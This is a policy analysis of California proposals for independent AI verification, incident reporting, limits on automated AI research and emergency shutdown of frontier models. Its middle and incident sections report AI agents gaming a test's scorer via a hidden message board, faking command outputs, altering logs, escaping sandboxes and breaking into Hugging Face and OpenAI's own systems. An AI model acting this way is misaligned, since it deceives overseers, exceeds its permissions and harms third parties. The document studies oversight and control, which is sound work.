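AB 1405 already requires the auditor to report the audit's scope, its results and the evidence behind them, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. Where appropriate, the report must also describe measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. The auditor signs the report and gives it to the audited company.

AB 1405 does not require the auditor to send the report to the state. SB 813 requires each IVO to send an annual report to GovOps and the legislature, but that report covers the IVO's own methods, governance and funding, and need not cover any particular developer's performance. An IVO could therefore find serious problems at a lab and meet all its reporting duties under SB 813 without telling the state about them.

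GovOps reportedly wants the state to receive unredacted verification reports. This would probably be the most important change to the reporting rules, because officials cannot order a developer to fix problems they do not know about.

According to Woodside, the report also calls for giving the state authority to require corrective action. After a failure, the state could then order the developer to fix the problem by a given date and penalize it if it refused. Legislators would have to decide how a developer could appeal, whether it could keep training the model in the meantime, and how large the penalty should be. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would matter little to a company with billions in revenue. GovOps proposes a separate power to order a shutdown in the most urgent cases.

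Failing to meet a standard under SB 813 does not currently create liability by itself. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, an audit can still be used as evidence for or against the developer.

Members of the public will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct through the GovOps website. Auditors may not stop their employees from reporting misconduct or punish them for doing so. GovOps may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

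### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The investigation that followed the Hugging Face break-in is the closest thing so far to a trial run of independent verification. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to OpenAI. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of their report as reposted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including the models' raw written reasoning. Greenblatt called this "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents.

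The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They could also explain why. Most often, the agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI would have had trouble convincing outsiders of that on its word alone.

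Stan reported that the analysis used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which works out at roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and the investigators used them on a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. The transcripts came almost entirely from one week, 7 to 13 July. At the same weekly cost, a verifier that examined the whole year would need about $21 million a year for each developer. Routine work would rely on samples and should cost far less, but the figure shows why a small nonprofit could not do this with its own money.

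The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, in line with their usual policy, but they did use its free computing credits. Without those credits or a similar sum from elsewhere, three people could hardly have analyzed so much material in six days. SB 813 does not mention free computing, but it directs GovOps to consider whether a verifier has any operational dependence on the company it assesses. A verifier that needs the company's credits to read the evidence seems close to being dependent in this way. GovOps could address this in the criteria due in May, for example by requiring developers to pay a fixed sum that the verifier could spend with any computing provider.

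A model may also be a poor judge of behavior that its own model family tends to excuse. Using another company's model would help, but the developer would then have to either send confidential transcripts outside its own systems or run a competitor's model inside them.

OpenAI's control over the inquiry's scope was a more serious limit than the money. The agreement restricted the inquiry to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. OpenAI also chose the period the inquiry covered, although the misuse of message boards had started in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. A state verifier would most need to answer the questions the agreement left out.

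METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was therefore more a study of what the agents did than an audit of the company. METR has since urged independent investigations into root causes, including whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's remedies would be reliable. Six days should not become the standard length of an audit. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

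The case also shows why "full access" should include original logs that the models cannot reach. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents deliberately faked outputs to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the fakes that the investigators saw were tests and easy to spot. Agents also altered some activity logs, but these were copies of the data, not the source of the transcripts. A verifier that receives only a developer's summaries, or logs that the AI can edit, may be checking a record that the AI has changed.

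### Enough verifiers, and enough trust

No IVO exists yet, and few people could staff one. Policymakers increasingly depend on a new profession of AI evaluators, who mostly audit systems for the companies that make them, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Even the METR inquiry into one of the year's most serious incidents had only three people, drawn from two organizations.

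The number of evaluators needed depends on the model of oversight. If ten developers each had an embedded team of eight, California would need 80 evaluators, not counting managers or people to test models elsewhere. Recruiting that many over a few years is feasible, but many of the best candidates work at the labs, which can pay more than a nonprofit. The 12-month rule would also bar recent employees from inspecting the systems they know best, though they could inspect another lab's models in the meantime.

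AB 1405 makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the market. A licensed accountant or firm that follows the profession's rules counts as meeting the act's independence requirements, and also its reporting requirements if the report covers the required subjects. Accountants could check whether a company followed its procedures and kept proper records. Testing whether a model can design a pathogen or break out of its test environment requires different skills, so the larger firms would have to hire specialists before they could credibly seek designation as IVOs.

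Developers have good reason to worry that verifiers could leak confidential information. Someone embedded in a lab could learn its training methods, which may be worth more to a rival than a copy of one model. AB 1405 restricts auditors from taking jobs with the company they are auditing, but its employment rules don't cover jobs with that company's competitors. Noncompete agreements are generally unenforceable in California, so a developer would have to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law. Auditors must also keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, which would make their archives attractive to hackers.

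The current redaction rules cover the verifiers' own documents. An IVO may redact its annual report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted report for five years. Auditors may also redact trade secrets from the operating procedures they give GovOps.

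It would be sensible to produce two versions of each report of findings on developers, a complete one for the state and a redacted one for the public. A bill would have to exempt the complete version from public records requests and say who decides on the redactions. In the METR inquiry, OpenAI made the redactions, but the investigators were able to state that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, so the public had to take less on trust. A bill could require the same statement from every IVO. The state would also need secure storage and a small number of cleared staff, since a complete report might describe exactly how to get past a model's safeguards.

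Supporters accept that many of these details are unsettled but say this does not justify waiting. Andrew Freedman of Fathom expected disagreements over "logistics, timing, and costs" but wanted the report to prompt immediate action. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said companies should not "get to grade their own safety" and promised to pursue independent verification starting in January. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or act under his existing powers. He could use those powers to speed up certification, but only the legislature can impose the mandate.

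AVERI also supported having IVOs monitor recursive self-improvement first. This may be the best way to handle the shortage of verifiers, because a few teams could start with the most dangerous work at a few labs while the state writes the other standards and trains more people.

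## Reports on safety incidents and on AI research done by AI

SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but its definition of an incident didn't cover the most serious ones of 2026. GovOps recommends a wider definition and much shorter reporting deadlines. It also recommends that labs regularly report figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI, which SB 53 doesn't require.

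### What developers must report now

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
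- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three require harm that has already happened. The law firm O'Melveny lists modifying a model alongside gaining access to it, so tampering counts as well as theft. But if thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft. If the thieves used the copy in an attack a year later, the developer would have to report the theft only after learning of the connection.

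The fourth event needs no injury, but it leaves out deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. This exception is sensible because labs run such tests to find dangerous behavior, and having to report every instance they find might discourage testing. But a model can also do more than the test called for. In April 2026 a researcher challenged an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a sealed-off test environment and report back, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The model did so, but it also built a route to the wider internet. A better exception would stop applying once a model goes beyond what the test called for.

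A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES, as WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) explains. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

### How reporting worked in 2026

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured. KQED gave a second reason: the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

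The second reason is weaker than the first. The exception covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Later that month, after Snow spoke, METR's investigators reported that agents had faked outputs. A lawyer could therefore argue that the fourth event on the list had occurred, provided the behavior also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

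SB 53 did not require developers to report other incidents either. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI. Reuters later tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website, and Mission Local noted that SB 53 did not cover that incident either. The public learned of these incidents because a company chose to disclose them or a journalist found out.

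Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. A lack of reports could therefore mean either that nothing reportable has happened or that companies are ignoring the law, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

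A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is fair for ordinary hacking, but legislators wrote in the act's findings, reproduced by AGORA, that timely reports help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. AI agents that break into another company without being instructed to seem to be a good example of such capabilities.

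So the main problem in 2026 was the definition. If the deadline had been two hours, OpenAI would still have owed the state nothing.

### What GovOps would change

The Governor's release says only that the state should expand incident reporting. The details below are as reported:

| | SB 53 now | GovOps's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
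| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if death or injury results | Attempted theft reportable too, even if nobody comes to harm |

The change to the urgent deadline could create a gap. SB 53 defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, while the present 24-hour rule applies to a danger to one person. If a bill replaced the present trigger with the catastrophic one, a developer whose model was about to cause one person's death would have 48 hours instead of 24. Drafters could avoid this by keeping both triggers.

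A bill would also need to define attempted theft. A leading lab probably receives phishing emails every day, some of them presumably from people who want its models. If each email counted, Cal OES would receive thousands of useless reports. A workable rule might cover only attempts in which an intruder reached a system that stores model weights or obtained credentials for one. It should also cover attempts by employees and the lab's own AI agents, since either could copy a model from the inside.

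Newsom wanted to cover loss-of-control incidents like the summer's breakouts. To do that, a bill would have to drop the requirement that loss of control cause death or injury. It would also have to define loss of control, because the term could otherwise include minor errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong file.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin reported that OpenAI would define these as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It probably wouldn't cover another OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in July and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, or agents that compromised OpenAI's own research computers.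 Outsiders are least likely to discover incidents inside a lab, so legislators should be reluctant to leave them out.

### When the clock would start

SB 53 counts the reporting deadline from when the developer discovers the incident, but it does not define discovery. A disagreement of a day or two over when that happened rarely matters with a 15-day deadline, but it could decide whether a company broke the law if the deadline is 48 hours.

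In the July case, a 48-hour period might have started at any of several points, depending on how a court read "discovering". OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

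If the reporting deadline runs from when a company concludes that an incident meets the legal definition, the company can delay its report by investigating slowly. If it runs from the first automated alert, most reports will be false alarms. The best starting point is probably when any employee responsible for safety or security has reasonable grounds to believe an incident has occurred. A bill could also count the deadline from a credible outside warning by a victim or an embedded verifier.

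### What a first report could say

SB 53 requires a report to give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could supply most of this within two days and can amend the report as it learns more.

For the Hugging Face attack, a 48-hour report might have said that agents in a hacking test had reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software service, that they had used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems, and whether the test was still running. It could not have explained why the agents did this. In mid-August, a month after Hugging Face announced the breach, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described newly revealed details of how the agents had cooperated. METR's count of about 700 agents in the attack came later.

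A rule that required developers to give an incident's cause within 48 hours would mostly produce guesses. Asking for the basic facts first and an explanation later, perhaps after 30 days, would be better. European data protection law similarly gives companies 72 hours, in general, to notify regulators of a data breach and lets them send the information in phases.

The staffing needed is modest for a company with $500 million in revenue, but it has to be in place before an incident. If agents escape at 6 p.m. on a Friday and weekend hours count toward the deadline, the report is due by 6 p.m. on Sunday. The company would need someone on call who can recognize a reportable incident, an engineer who can stop the model without destroying the evidence, and a lawyer or executive with authority to file. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) already advises developers to set up internal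 procedures for escalating incidents, because even the present deadlines are strict. A smaller frontier developer might find it harder to keep three such people available every weekend.

The lack of rules on keeping records is a bigger gap. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. A developer could file a report on time and then delete the logs in a routine cleanup. A bill could require companies to preserve the version of the model involved, the transcripts of its activity, the network logs, and a dated record of each alert and who saw it. The record of alerts would also settle most disputes about when the reporting period began. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and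 when, was still an open question.

### Speed, accuracy and secrecy

OpenAI's agents had found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetches software packages, and other labs may run similar services. A warning within 48 hours could have let those labs check their own systems, but only if Cal OES had passed it on. A shorter deadline therefore also requires agency staff who can read reports on weekends and know whom to contact.

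With a shorter deadline, some early reports will be wrong. A company might fear that a mistaken report would later count as a false statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53's good-faith exception should protect an honest first report. A bill could make that protection explicit so that lawyers do not respond to the shorter deadline by making every report as vague as possible.

Companies can also report candidly because the reports stay confidential. *SB 53* exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Developers and members of the public file them through a secure portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. From 2027, Cal OES will publish anonymized annual summaries.

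Confidentiality makes sense while a security flaw is open, but it is hard to justify once the developer has fixed it. Leaving developers' names out of the summaries will not hide much, since there are only a few frontier developers and anyone who follows the news could often guess which one a summary describes. If no breakout in 2026 was reportable, the first summary may not include any of them. The state could instead publish a short account of each serious incident once the danger has passed, naming the developer and leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

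A shorter deadline could also limit which federal incident-reporting standards can replace the state's. Cal OES may currently accept a federal standard if it is about as strict as California's, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A federal rule with a 72-hour deadline would easily qualify today, but it might not if California required reports within 48 hours.

### Quarterly figures on automated research

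Besides reports of incidents that have already happened, GovOps wants early warning if AI gradually takes over the work of building its successors. Large frontier developers would reportedly submit quarterly figures on how they allocate computing power and training data, and on the share of their research done by AI. An IVO would check the figures.

These developers could include the new figures in the same filing as the summaries of internal risk they already send Cal OES, but a bill would have to stop them from choosing their own schedule for that filing.

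Computing power is the easiest of the three to report. The software that assigns jobs to a lab's chips records who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. A lab could use those records to report what fraction of its computing power served customers, trained new models, ran research experiments or ran its own AI agents. An IVO could compare the totals with electricity and cloud bills.

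The figures on training data would presumably show how much of a model's training relied on other models. If one model writes practice problems, solves them and grades the answers to train its successor, people have had little part in the training, even if an engineer started it.

### Why the share is hard to measure

Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes thinking of an idea. An AI agent then writes all of the code, 5,000 lines, and runs all 40 experiments overnight, and in the morning the researcher picks the best result. The researcher made both important decisions, so the share of the research done by AI could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on how it is measured.

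The share of code written by AI is the most obvious measure of AI's role in research, but it is already the least informative. AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, also said the companies were starting to train AI to do the whole research process. Because the share of code is already close to 100 percent, it can't rise much as AI takes on more of that process.

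Several other measures would keep changing:

- the share of experimental computing used by jobs that agents started without a person's approval;
- the typical time an agent works before a person steps in;
- the share of research proposals that came from AI and that the lab then adopted;
- how much longer a sample of tasks takes when the lab randomly assigns some of them to staff without AI;
- how fast the lab's models are improving compared with an earlier period.

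The last two measure AI's effect on the pace of research rather than its share of the work. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast as people, and the tasks are done one after another, research as a whole goes 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. With *k* at 10, increasing the share from 80 to 95 percent raises the overall speed from about 3.6 to 6.9 times the original. The tasks that people still do limit the overall speed, so a small increase in a high share can matter a great deal. The formula is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the time that experiments take to run.

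METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR also concluded that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

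An IVO would have to do work similar to that study every quarter. The study took METR staff several months, even with deep access to the company, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). At that pace, an IVO would barely finish one report before the next was due. Quarterly checks would probably have to cover simpler figures, such as computing by job type, with a full study of the pace of progress once a year.

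### The standby power to cap

GovOps reportedly recommends no immediate cap on automated research, but the state would gain authority to impose one later, for example by limiting the share of its computing that a developer may use for such work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said the report includes a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). But the Governor of California's release describes a "power to cap", which matches the reported recommendation better.

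Suppose a lab has 200,000 chips. It uses 100,000 to serve customers, 60,000 to train its next models and 40,000 for research experiments. Agents choose and run 60 percent of the experiments, which takes 24,000 chips, or 12 percent of the lab's total. Suppose the state then caps automated research at 10 percent.

If the cap applies to all the lab's computing, agents may use 20,000 chips, and the lab has to move 4,000 to other work. If it applies only to research computing, agents may use 4,000 chips, and the lab has to move 20,000. The first cap would barely affect the lab, but the second would force it to reorganize its research. If AI also designed the large training runs, and the state counted those as automated research, the total for automated research would be 84,000 chips, or 42 percent of the lab's computing, before any cap.

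A cap on the share of computing also loosens as a lab grows. If this lab bought another 100,000 chips, 10 percent of its total would be 30,000, more than its agents used before the cap. Better algorithms would have a similar effect, because each chip would support more research. A fixed limit on the amount of computing would be tighter, but the state would have to revise it often.

The definition of RSI needs as much care as the percentage. The Governor's release describes an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Read literally, that would let a lab avoid any cap by having one person approve whatever the agents proposed. Ziosi and colleagues similarly define RSI as AI fully automating AI research and development. Both definitions describe full automation, but a cap would be most useful before a lab reached that point.

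According to the release, the power is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm, but a bill would need a more exact trigger. Anthropic's safety policy has one, a threshold that applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra judged from METR's study that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. The company said on 10 November that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

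This would be easy to dispute as a legal trigger. A company could point to the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times, and the state to the top. A trigger based on computing by job type would be less meaningful but much easier to prove. The state could combine the two by using the computing figure to prompt an investigation and requiring a verifier's finding before any cap took effect.

### Whether the state should have this power

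Kokotajlo argued well for limits in his testimony. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 50 percent by the end of 2028. He warned that labs would then run swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, and that people would depend on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening. If he is right, a state that waited for clear proof of danger might no longer be able to check it. Cotra's rough extrapolation is even faster, with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arriving within a year if the acceleration compounds.

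Those forecasts are also the best argument for creating the power before anyone needs it. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January. A lab working at twice the old pace would make two years' progress in the year the state waited for a law.

Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far automation could go, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. METR's study is newer and suggests rapid acceleration, but it covers only one company, and a doubling of speed does not show that the speed will double again.

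Competition is a harder objection, because a cap would slow the labs that obey California law but not developers the state cannot reach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has stopped short of calling for a pause on AI development, telling Mission Local that countless open models are already available and that many come from overseas. A cap would do less harm if the capped labs were far ahead than if rivals were close behind, so the state would need to know the size of their lead before using the power.

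A cap could also slow safety research, since labs increasingly use agents for that too. Legislators could exempt safety research, but then every lab would have a reason to label its work that way. Some projects also improve both safety and capability. For example, a better method for finding a model's mistakes makes that model safer and the next one more capable.

None of these objections is a strong reason to reject the quarterly reports, which would slow nobody down much and would help the state judge whether a cap's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They are better reasons to limit how the state uses caps, for instance by having each cap expire after six months unless a verifier finds that the danger remains. To base a cap on a lab's past figures, the state would need several quarters of reports, so legislators who want it to be able to impose one by 2028 would have to start the reporting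 in 2027.

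## Containment plans and emergency shutdown orders

Verification and incident reports could help the state identify a dangerous model, but they would not stop it. GovOps therefore proposes requiring developers of the largest models to have a risk containment protocol, which is a tested plan for restricting or stopping a model. It also proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown if a company fails to contain an emergency itself.

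Shutdown requirements had been out of favor since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. TechRepublic noted that the experts he then convened did not mention a kill switch in their 2025 report. The governor's press release cites dozens of recent breakouts as the reason for the change.

### Why one switch would not be enough

In his September order, Newsom asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models. Shutting down a model can mean turning off many machines, because a lab may run thousands of copies at once in several data centers. Some copies answer the public's questions, some write code for the lab's staff, and others work as agents for days at a time. Turning off the public chatbot would leave the rest running, and it would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, in which the main model was unreleased.

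GovOps reportedly wants the protocol to work at four levels instead. A company might use them like this:

- **Computing power:** cut the number of chips a model can use, or stop a training run.
- **AI agents:** halt the agents' tasks and cancel their access to outside accounts and systems.
- **Internal access:** limit which employees and internal programs can use the model.
- **Public deployment:** withdraw the model from customers, or disable one of its features.

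With several levels, a company can match its response to the danger. If its agents start entering other companies' systems, it can halt every agent but keep running the chatbot that helps people write letters. If a released model turns out to give expert help with making a pathogen, the company can withdraw it from the public but let a few researchers keep access to find out why.

A full shutdown can also cause harm, for example if a hospital uses the model to sort urgent messages or a utility uses it to schedule repairs. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and a new bill could include the same requirement.

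Employees may also act sooner if they can take a smaller step. An engineer whose only choices are to do nothing or turn off a product that earns millions of dollars a day will probably wait for more evidence. The same engineer might suspend one group of agents within minutes if that were an option.

If a protocol has several shutdown levels, a company might choose the mildest one even when it isn't enough. A good protocol would therefore include a default for cases where nobody can tell which copies are misbehaving. The safest default is to stop all of them and restore service in stages.

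### What a company would have to do

SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to be able to shut a model down. Under the GovOps proposal, they would reportedly have to write and test a containment protocol, have an IVO verify it and have a senior official certify it.

The written protocol would need to specify who can stop a model and when. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article from a trade blog on risk management, advises companies to name a decision-maker and a deputy for each stage of an emergency. It also recommends concrete triggers, such as a model acting outside its test environment. A protocol should also cover restarting, because a company could otherwise stop a model and restart it an hour later without fixing anything.

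Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, Johnson reported. This is sensible because an untested plan may fail for simple reasons, such as an expired password or a data center missing from the list. Bureau of AI calls an order that a company can't carry out "a paper control". It suggests starting with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary emergency, then running a live drill where possible. The company would record how long the shutdown took, which other systems stopped working and what went wrong.

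A bill would have to define a successful drill. Suppose a lab is running 10,000 copies of a model and its drill stops 9,990 of them within five minutes. The ten still running could be the ones causing the trouble. The standard should therefore specify how quickly a company must stop most copies and how it must account for every remaining one.

Live drills on a public product would annoy customers, so a company could run them on a small share of its servers or during scheduled maintenance. It would have less excuse to skip full drills on internal agents.

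Newsom had asked for an IVO to verify the switch "on an ongoing basis". A single test would go out of date quickly, because a lab changes the system it must be able to stop whenever it opens a new data center or gives its agents new permissions. Legislators could require a drill every few months and another after any major change. The IVO could choose the date without warning the lab and check the results against original logs.

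A verifier would find it awkward to report that a paying client had failed a drill. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to Johnson. GovOps suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself.

The senior official's certification would make one person answerable for the plan. Since 2002, federal law has similarly required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports, and either can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. California legislators would have to decide whether an AI executive would face any personal penalty, since SB 53's fines apply to developers.

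They should also be careful about what the executive has to certify. An executive can certify that the company ran the drills, reported the results accurately and fixed the failures, but nobody can honestly promise that the company will always be able to stop its models. GovOps also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who might be the people most willing to report a false certification.

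### From a warning to a shutdown order

In most emergencies, the company would follow its own protocol without a state order. GovOps reportedly sets two conditions for a shutdown order. The state must have a credible reason to believe that a model poses an imminent threat of catastrophe or a major loss of control. The company must also be unable or unwilling to contain it.

Suppose a verifier working inside a lab notices at 9 a.m. that the lab's agents have taken over computers at a water utility and are moving on to a second utility. The verifier alerts the lab and Cal OES. The protocol calls for halting the agents, but the lab's executives think the verifier has misread the logs and want a day to investigate. At 11 a.m. a state official asks them to halt the agents anyway, and they refuse.

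The official could then issue a shutdown order, which would take effect at once. The company would have to stop the agents before going to court. A judge might hear from the verifier and the company's engineers on Thursday, then uphold, narrow or cancel the order.

If the executives had halted the agents at 9:30, the state would have had no grounds for an order. The power is therefore much narrower than the phrase "kill switch" implies. Officials could not shut down a model they thought dangerous while its developer was dealing with the danger.

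The July break-in probably would not have led to a shutdown order either, because nobody could have told the state which company to contact until after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion. Better monitoring and faster incident reports would have helped more in that case than the power to order a shutdown.

If a company is unable to act, an order would only tell it to do something it has already failed to do. The state might then need help from the cloud, internet and power companies that keep the model running.

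### Orders that a company could contest first

Most failures would not be emergencies. For example, a verifier might find that a lab had skipped two containment drills or given too many employees access to an unreleased model. The state could then issue a corrective-action order requiring the lab to fix the problem by a certain date. The lab could reportedly contest this kind of order before it took effect.

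| | Corrective-action order | Emergency shutdown order |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reason | The company has not met a safety requirement | A model poses an imminent threat, and the company cannot or will not contain it |
| When the order takes effect | After the company has had a chance to contest it | Immediately |
| The company's position during a challenge | It can probably carry on as before | It must keep the model shut down unless a court lifts the order |

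The difference comes from how much harm a delay would do. If a lab and the state spend two months arguing over how often to hold drills, the public faces some extra risk, but a hearing will probably produce a better rule. An order to shut down AI agents inside a water utility would be pointless after two months of argument.

Some threats would be serious but not yet imminent, so the state could not order a shutdown. Suppose a verifier concludes that a model will probably be able to escape the lab's controls after six more weeks of training. If the company contested a corrective order for three months, it could finish the training before anyone ruled. Legislators could set a short deadline for such challenges, perhaps two weeks, or let a judge pause the training while the case continued.

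They would also need to prevent the state from using the emergency power as a shortcut. An agency losing a dispute over a corrective order might call the same problem an emergency. A bill could require the official to explain in writing what had changed.

### What legislators would have to settle

The Governor's release says only that "the state" could order a shutdown "in an emergency". Bureau of AI pointed out that summaries of the proposal do not say what evidence would justify an order, and the same is true of a House bill with a similar federal power. The reported conditions help, but a bill would still have to define a lot.

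One open question is **which official would decide** whether to order a shutdown. Cal OES already receives incident reports and handles emergencies at all hours, but it is less involved in AI testing than GovOps, which will oversee the IVOs. The Attorney General has lawyers who can defend an order in court. But Johnson reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks the same week the recommendations came out, and a company would reasonably object if its opponent in a lawsuit could also shut down its product. The director of Cal OES is probably the best choice, with a duty to consult GovOps and the company's IVO if time allows. Whoever holds the power will need a deputy who can act when they are away.

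The **standard of evidence** is harder. "Credible reason to believe" appears to require less than proof that a catastrophe is more likely than not, and it should. Ignoring harm to customers, a shutdown is worth its cost when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the shutdown prevents a catastrophe, *H* is the harm and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. A company with $18 billion in annual revenue earns about $50 million a day, so stopping all its products for three days would cost about $150 million. If the threatened harm were $1 billion, the lowest figure for property damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the shutdown would be worth it at a probability above 15 percent. If the harm were $100 billion, 0.15 percent would be enough.

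Halting one experimental model for three days might cost $2 million, which would be justified if the probability of a $1 billion harm were at least 0.2 percent. The levels in the containment protocol therefore matter for the state's orders as well as the company's decisions. Officials with weak evidence could order a limited step and save the full shutdown for a stronger case. A court would not use these numbers directly, since nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, but a bill could require officials to order the least disruptive measure that would contain the threat.

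The proposal reportedly also covers a "major loss of control", which SB 53 does not define. The act's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is a useful starting point. It covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it can apply to a model that has never been released. A bill could define a major loss of control as one that the developer cannot promptly end and that could foreseeably lead to harm on the scale described in that definition.

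The recommendations also leave open how long an order would last. An end date would require the state to return with better evidence to keep the model shut down, instead of leaving the burden on the company to get it back. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it can generally last no more than 14 days unless extended. A shutdown order might sensibly expire sooner, perhaps after seven days, unless a judge extended it. The company should also be able to end it early by showing that it has fixed the problem.

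An order limited to models running in California would achieve little. A lab based in San Francisco may run its agents in Oregon or Virginia, and those agents can attack a Californian hospital from either place. The state would have a strong case for ordering a company based in California to stop the agents, but a weaker one for ordering a company based elsewhere to stop serving customers in Texas. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. But that law controlled sales within California, whereas a shutdown order could directly end sales outside it.

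A shutdown order can do little about weights that a developer has already released. The developer can take down the official copy and stop offering updates, but it cannot turn off copies that other people have downloaded. SB 1047 dealt with this by defining a full shutdown to include only models under the developer's control. A new bill would probably have to do the same, or no company that releases open-weight models could comply. For those models, the state's only good opportunity to act is before release, through standards and testing.

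### Whether the state may act before a hearing

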